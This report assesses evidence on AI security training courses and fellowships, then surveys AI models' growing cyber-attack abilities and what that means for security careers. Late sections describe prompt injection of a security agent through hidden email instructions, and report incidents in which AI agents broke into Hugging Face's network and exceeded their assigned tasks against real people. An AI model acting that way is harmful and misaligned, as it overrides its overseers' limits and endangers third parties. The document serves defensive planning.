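The teams in the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* should have finished by about the middle of 2026, but no list of their projects seems to be public. AI Security Forum hopes that people who attend its bootcamp will "feel equipped to understand and implement defenses", which is closer to confidence than to skill, and it reports no outcomes either. The lack of published results doesn't mean that the courses failed, since the small teams that run them may have put their time into the next class instead.

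One series of AI security workshops does have a published evaluation, *Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners*, by Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, who ran the workshops at Loyola University Chicago. The table compares the series with the specialist programmes and with three programmes in neighbouring fields. A dash means no results seem to be public.

| Programme | Satisfaction | Knowledge | Realistic tasks | Later work |
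|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, both classes | – | – | – | – |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | – | – | – | – |
| Heron fellowship | – | – | – | – |
| Loyola workshops | Ratings from 2 and 5 people | Quiz scores from the same people | Labs observed, no scores | – |
| MATS | Alumni surveys | – | Mentors' ratings, no starting point | Jobs and papers |
| Apart Research | Testimonials | – | – | Jobs and papers |
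| GitHub's fund | Testimonials | – | – | Changes to participants' software projects |

The evidence from GitHub's programme comes closest to showing that training makes systems safer. GitHub reports that during the programme the maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source project, wrote an incident response plan, audited their automated workflows and adopted more security tools. But GitHub is describing its own programme, and nobody knows what the maintainers would have done without it. They were also securing software they already ran, which is easier to arrange than bringing in an outsider to protect an AI developer's model weights.

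### The Loyola workshops

Loyola ran the workshops twice, on weekday evenings. Each session had an hour of lecture or panel discussion and an hour of laboratory work. The second series condensed the topics of 12 sessions into six and moved some lectures to video.

| | 12 workshops over six months, 2024 | 6 workshops over six weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 26 | 30 |
| Finished | 5 (19%) | 11 (37%) |
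| Took the test beforehand | No results published | 19 |
| Answered the final survey | 2 | 5 |
| Median score on AI security, before | Not published | 13% |
| Median score on AI security, after | Not published separately | 47% |

Nazari and colleagues report in their abstract that participants' knowledge of security improved, and that the shorter series had comparable learning outcomes and a better completion rate. The groups were too small to support the claim about completion. If both formats had the same true completion rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The data are consistent with the shorter series having a completion rate anywhere from 6 percentage points lower to 40 points higher. The two groups also came from different backgrounds, with 58% of the first and 30% of the second coming from industry, so even a reliable gap might not have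 been due to length.

The evidence on knowledge is even weaker. Both people who answered the first survey got 24 of 30 questions right, but without a starting score, it's impossible to tell whether they learned anything. In the second series, the rise from 13% to 47% compares 19 people at the start with the five who remained at the end, and those five may already have known the most.

The published averages are consistent with nobody having learned anything, although that is unlikely. Before the workshops, 19 people averaged 20% on 15 questions about AI security, or about 57 right answers in total. The five who took the final test got 3, 6, 7, 12 and 14 right, or 42 in total. If those five had scored the same at the start, the other 14 would have had about 15 right answers between them, and the median for all 19 could still have been two out of 15, or 13%. Only the five people's own starting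 scores could rule this out. The organisers may well have those scores, because they gave gift cards to people who completed the programme and both tests.

The claim of comparable learning outcomes therefore rests on comparing two people with five others who took a different test. Nazari and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and their follow-up short. They also report 78 participants, although the two enrolments add up to 56.

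Satisfaction was mixed. Both respondents in the first series called the lectures excellent. In the second, the five respondents rated the lectures 3.2 out of 5 on average and the clarity of the laboratory assignments 2.8, and one complained about having to buy computing power for the assignments. An independent evaluator who attended all six sessions noticed that some participants did not know how to unzip a file. This is probably the study's most useful result for other organisers, and Nazari and colleagues now recommend a skills check or a compulsory preparatory module.

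We would learn little about training people to protect model weights even from a large, clean version of this study. The workshops were for people who work with AI, and about six in ten participants had formal training in it. Half of the first group and 43% of the second had some formal training in security. The workshops covered subjects such as bias, explainability and attacks on a model's inputs, but included little on how a spy might copy a model out of a data centre.

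### Do people act on what they learn?

Nazari and colleagues cite a much larger study that shows why a quiz is not enough. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. For eight months in 2023, its security staff sent them fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages attackers use to trick people into clicking a harmful link.

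All employees had to take a security awareness course once a year. People who had just taken it clicked no less often than people who had taken it ten months earlier, which is evidence that the course didn't work. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The organisation also randomly divided its employees into five groups. Four groups saw some form of lesson whenever they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's. More than half of the visits to the lessons ended within ten seconds.

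These were hospital staff taking obligatory training, so the result can't be generalized to engineers who give up a week's holiday to study confidential computing, but the same measurement problems apply. Earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found better quiz scores soon after awareness training, but the gains disappeared within four or five months, and in one case within a month. A test on the last afternoon of a bootcamp would probably overstate the course's lasting effect.

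The difficulty of the test also affects the results. The easiest fake email to spot fooled 1.8% of those who received it, and the hardest fooled 30.8%. An employer who sent the hardest first and the easiest last would see failures fall by 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything. A bootcamp could likewise mistake an easier final exercise for improvement if it compared results from its first and last exercises.

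Employees who completed more of the interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on phishing links later. Ho and colleagues don't attribute this to the lessons, because people who finish a lesson may have been more careful all along. Most of the career data from research fellowships has the same limitation.

### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS says that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another call for applications, MATS gives nearly the same figures for alumni in general. Both sets of figures cover all of AI safety, and protecting model weights is a small specialty within it.

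*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey, answered by 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of those who replied, 78% described their work as research on aligning or controlling AI, which is about 56 of some 157 alumni. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. People with good news are more likely to fill in a survey, so 78% may be too high.

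A later survey, from 2025, had 123 alumni respondents. It attracted successful alumni, so its results should be treated as an upper bound, according to an unsigned analysis on a site about MATS selection. Thirty-two people credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The order is doubtful, because the analyst's written summary ranks connections and CVs above skills, contrary to these counts. A stronger CV helps the person who has it, but it doesn't increase the amount of security work done if employers merely choose a programme's graduates over equally good candidates.

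Figures from Apart Research, Heron's partner, are even harder to interpret. In an appeal for donations, Apart Research reported 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements by November 2025. It also reported more than 5,000 participants in its hackathons, weekend research competitions from which it picks people for longer programmes. If all 30 people placed were fellows, they would make up 29% of the fellows, but less than 1% of all participants.

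Individual stories are more informative. Zainab Ali Majid, a former breach investigator who now leads a MATS stream, traces all her work in AI security back to Apart. She is the kind of person these programmes want to reach and is well placed to judge what helped her. But her story is one of those Apart calls its best case studies. Apart also describes its programme as having "a wide entry and a narrow exit", with the most support going to people who have already produced good work.

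### People who would have moved anyway

Selection bias arises when the people in a programme differ from others in ways that affect the result. A competitive programme admits able, motivated people who want to change careers, and many of them would have changed careers without it. Suppose 60% of a class work in the field a year later, but so do 45% of equally good applicants who missed a place. The course then raised the share by only 15 percentage points.

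Selection bias is probably strong here. The Singapore organisers favoured candidates who were already interested in frontier AI risk, and according to 80,000 Hours, an experienced engineer can start applying for jobs without a course. If organisers choose strong applicants, their graduates will look impressive even if the course teaches them little.

People who narrowly missed a place are a good comparison group if selection near the borderline is partly luck, and data from MATS suggest that it is. MATS (2026) reports that its summer programme had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them. However, mentors rated only the people who were admitted,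 who vary less than applicants as a whole, so any predictor looks weaker than it would among all applicants.

### A better test

The Singapore organisers could have made the comparison fairer still by picking the 24 best applicants and drawing lots for the 12 places. They would have trained just as many people, and the two groups would have differed only by chance. Organisers who want the strongest 12 could admit a few clear favourites directly and leave them out of the comparison, but the study would take longer.

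All 24 would do a practical task before the course. The Singapore selection process already included a short work exercise, which could serve as the starting measurement. Heron asks applicants to its AI Security Fellowship for a work sample, but samples from different specialties can't be compared.

In a suitable task, each person would have three hours to study the plans of a fictional developer's system containing ten planted weaknesses, such as a backup link without a traffic limit or a key server that still accepts old firmware. They would list the weaknesses, estimate how long a theft would take and propose repairs. Two experienced engineers would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them or when, and would subtract points for false alarms. Exact criteria matter because, in the MATS data, mentors' separate ratings of a fellow mostly reflect one overall impression.

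After the course, both groups would do a second task about a different system. Half of each group would get system A first and half system B, so any difference in difficulty would cancel out. The organisers should pay the people who didn't get a place on the course to come back, since otherwise the final test could end up like Loyola's. A third task after 12 months would show whether the skills had lasted.

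At 12 months the organisers would also ask everyone the same questions about their work. They should decide beforehand what counts as a career move, for example spending at least half of one's working time protecting AI systems or checking how well they are protected. To measure whether systems became safer, they could ask each person to name a defence they had installed, a flaw they had fixed or an audit finding that a developer had acted on, and ask a colleague to confirm it. Some employers will refuse to give details, but many could confirm the general type of change.

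People who missed a place may get in later, which makes the two groups harder to compare. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the MATS applicants had applied before. The usual remedy is to count people in the group they first belonged to, whatever they did afterwards. This makes the course look somewhat less effective than it is, but it stops organisers from moving successful people into the group that makes the course look better.

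### How many people it takes

Suppose that 30% of people change careers without the course and 60% do with it. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the share who move without the course and *p*₂ the share who move with it. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 40 people in each group, more than three classes of 12 can supply.

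| Share who move, without and with the course | People needed in each group | Classes of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 21 | 2 |
| 30% and 60% | 40 | 4 |
| 30% and 50% | 91 | 8 |
| 30% and 40% | 354 | 30 |

Doubling the rate of career moves would be a remarkable result for a week's course, yet a study of a single class would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it. A smaller effect could go undetected for years. A larger comparison group helps a little. If it had 63 people, as many as were on MATS's waiting list, 30 trained people would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60%.

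Skills are quicker to test because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no result. Comparing one class of 12 with 12 people who missed a place could detect a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which would put the average trainee above 88% of the untrained group. A good course might achieve that on tasks it directly prepares people for. If each person completed two tasks and two markers each spent half an hour on every answer, marking would take 48 hours in total, less than the 64 hours that one mentor might give a team of fellows.

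To measure career outcomes, organisers would have to combine results from several classes. The AI Security Bootcamp's first two classes had room for at most 32 people in total, but they differed in length and in whom they taught, so their combined results would not measure either course. If organisers ran the seven-day format four times, with the same tasks and the same questions 12 months after each class, they would have a usable answer about a year after the fourth class.

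## Will AI systems do this work before the trainees can?

Testing a course over four classes would take more than a year. In the eight months to December 2026, AI models went from sometimes completing an attack on a weakly defended practice network to breaking into a hardened one on every completed attempt. Someone who starts training now could reasonably fear that AI systems will do the job before they can.

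### Eight months of attack tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model became the first to complete every step in April 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version in May, and in December AISI reported on a much harder range called Zero Energy.

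| Date | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
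| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The December results are much clearer. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, did not plant a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

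Between these tests, on 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. RAND expects a human security team to be able to find such flaws only at SL4.

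Human experts no longer have a price advantage either. In April, Bowley calculated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026) that a person would do Mythos Preview's job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two ranges are too different to compare directly, but few consultants would charge as little as $168 to attack a hardened network.

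In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by the time an expert would need. At that rate, task length would grow about fourteenfold during an 18-month training programme like the one Clinton ran at Google. Developers can also run many copies of a trained model, without the separate training that each person needs.

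### What the attack tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows's protections for stored credentials was also off because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error put the models in the position of an intruder who had already got inside but had no login.

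The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Its deputy technology chief said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

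State-level attackers are dangerous largely because they can evade detection, and in at least one test, a new model was barely better at this than an earlier one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, though the two companies may have tested different targets and meant different things by "hardened".

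The pace of progress is also disputed. Meserole told a US House subcommittee in June that the new models were following a long-standing trend (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). He heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. One of his main examples was a general programming test on which Mythos Preview scored 93%, when researchers had forecast about 87%. But on AISI's security tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend. Either way, a course that teaches the limits of today's models will soon be out of date.

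### What people still have to do

Twelve of RAND's 38 routes of attack involve entering a building or targeting people. An AI system can search access records for odd behaviour, but a person has to interview a candidate, respond to a frightened employee, and open a server to look for a part that shouldn't be there.

People also have to decide whether a defence is worth its drawbacks. A lower limit on outgoing traffic slows a thief but may also turn away customers. An AI system could estimate both effects, but a manager has to decide which matters more and answer for that decision to customers, auditors or a court.

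Even in software, finding flaws is only the first step. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Cisco argues that sorting such findings is becoming harder than producing them. At a frontier developer, somebody has to decide which flaws threaten the model's weights and whether a repair justifies interrupting a training run.

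This is a strong argument for keeping some specialists but a weaker one for training many. One experienced person with good AI tools might do work that now needs a team of five, and AI systems can draft requirements for that person to approve.

However, an AI defender is another system that needs protection. Meserole warns against giving an agent all three of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A security agent that reads internal logs, opens suspicious emails and sends reports to a supplier has all three. An attacker might hide instructions in an email and get the agent to send out private data. A specialist could divide the work among several agents, as long as one agent can't pass the attacker's instructions to the next.

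Somebody also has to test the agent before trusting it. Cisco gives the example of an agent that closes an alert about a real intrusion without anybody noticing. Reading a random sample of closed alerts will seldom reveal this, because real intrusions are rare, so planting test intrusions is more useful. If the agent catches all of 50 planted intrusions, its true failure rate on similar intrusions is probably below 6%.

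### When the agents were the intruders

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its network. OpenAI confirmed that its own models had broken in during an internal security test. It paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

AISI also had an incident, which it described as one of several across the sector. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a security test went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest security tests. With help from the NCSC, it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests.

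These incidents are good evidence of new work for security specialists, including at organizations other than AI developers. Security engineers already have many of the skills needed to contain agents, and Chaver had found hardly anyone doing so. The incidents are weaker evidence of new jobs, because AISI drew on several of its existing teams.

Better-trained models may reduce the problem. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But this was one company's test of its own models, and defenders have to plan for a model that behaves differently outside the test.

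### Jobs cut and jobs added

Intelligent CISO reports that 16% of organisations in SANS's 2026 survey said AI had led them to cut security staff. Among organisations whose roles had changed, the group that most often shrank was analysts who monitor networks and investigate alerts.

| Roles reduced | Share of organisations with role changes | Roles filled or added | Share of organisations adding roles |
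|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 32% | AI security specialists | 34% |
| Threat intelligence analysts | 26% | AI security engineers | 32% |
| Incident responders | 22% | AI governance analysts | 30% |

The percentages count organisations, not jobs, so they don't show whether new posts outnumber lost ones. But they do suggest that some experienced incident responders, whom the organisers of the Singapore bootcamp wanted as applicants, may now be looking for work.

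Cisco also describes the emerging job of AI forensics expert, which involves examining weights, training data and usage records after an AI system has failed or caused harm. It found only 197 postings in a year across the G7 countries for forensics work with AI skills.

In the longer term, AI could reduce the supply of experienced people. Beginners learn to recognise a real intrusion by sorting thousands of alerts, most of them false, and AI agents are now taking over that task. The specialist programmes depend on applicants whom employers have already trained for five or ten years. If employers stop hiring beginners in 2026, the programmes may have too few experienced applicants in the 2030s.

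The evidence is less clear on how AI tools affect the output of experts and novices. In the SANS survey, 49% of organisations reported less manual analysis, but that figure does not separate experienced analysts from beginners. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker, and Meserole calls for more studies that measure this. An IBM researcher on Cisco's panel expects people without expertise to approve an agent's recommendations too readily. If so, a beginner with an AI tool may seem as productive as an expert until the tool makes a mistake.

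Course organisers could test this cheaply by giving experienced engineers and beginners the same AI-written investigation, with five errors planted in it, and comparing how many errors each group finds and how long they take.

### Who gets the strongest tools

Developers restrict their most capable security tools because attackers could use them too. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it began adding about 150 more organisations, each vetted for security. Anthropic describes only organisations as members, so a trainee would normally need to work for one of them to get access.

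OpenAI's Daybreak is open to more people. It has two tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Blue offers a general model with adapted safeguards, and Red offers a specialised security model with almost no safeguards. OpenAI accepts applications for Blue from individuals as well as companies and governments, so a trainee at a small non-profit can apply, but approval is not automatic. GPT-6 Astra's advanced security functions went first to a small group of testers, and wider access through Blue was to follow.

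A bootcamp may not be able to get access for its whole class. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of the scheme, limited use to an organisation's approved internal users and ruled out third-party access, so a company could not have lent its account to 12 visitors.

Cost is another obstacle. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* lists intended recipients including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source projects. OpenAI wants them to use the money within six months. A non-profit training programme might qualify, but OpenAI asks applicants in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* what their organisation protects, and a bootcamp may have little to list.

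Most courses should therefore plan to use models that anyone can get. Trainees can use a weaker model to learn how to limit, test and correct an AI agent, and its more frequent mistakes may even help. The NCSC cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and it expects them to match Astra's security skills during 2027. Courses will then have better models to practise with, but the same models will be available to attackers who could never have got into Daybreak.

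### Training time against two forecasts

AISI's figures allow a rough short and long forecast. By May 2026, Mythos Preview could complete all six of AISI's longest security tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours. If 12 hours is the starting point, the number of months until models can complete a task that takes an expert *H* hours is

*d* × log₂(*H* / 12)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. The short forecast uses AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, and the long one its November 2025 estimate of 8 months.

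| Task, by expert's working time | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| One month (160 hours) | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |

AISI does not offer its trend as a prediction, and its tasks are self-contained attacks with no one defending. Both forecasts would be too early if progress slowed or if defending a real developer proved much harder than these tasks. They could also be too late, because AISI's longest tasks were already too easy to measure the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities.

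The SL5 standard's target date is 2028/2029. The next table shows how long someone who starts training in January 2027 could work before the end of 2028, and before models could handle year-long tasks under each forecast.

| Training | Finished | Months before the end of 2028 | Months before spring 2029 | Months before spring 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-week course | January 2027 | 23 | 26 | 50 |
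| Four-month fellowship | April 2027 | 20 | 23 | 47 |
| 18-month programme | June 2028 | 6 | 9 | 33 |
| Ten years of experience | December 2036 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A short course or fellowship for experienced engineers is worthwhile even under the short forecast. A beginner who needs ten years to prepare would be too late under either forecast, unless the work still needs many people in the late 2030s.

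Under the short forecast, courses should first teach people to write requirements for chips and buildings. AI may speed up the design but not the construction, so the requirements have to be right in 2027. Courses should then cover threat modelling, limits on what AI agents may do, and tests that show when those agents fail. They should also teach vetting and how to handle insiders early on. Writing detection rules and searching for flaws by hand can wait, because models are already good at similar tasks.

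Under the long forecast, a graduate has about four years to use technical skills, so more practice in investigating intrusions and building isolated systems makes sense. Threat modelling should still come first, since it helps an engineer decide what to build and whether to accept an AI system's proposal.

Under either forecast, beginners need to learn in a different order from experienced engineers. An experienced engineer can learn to supervise an AI agent in a few days, but a beginner first has to do some of the agent's work by hand. Cisco points out that people can't check a machine's analysis of network traffic unless they can read the traffic themselves.
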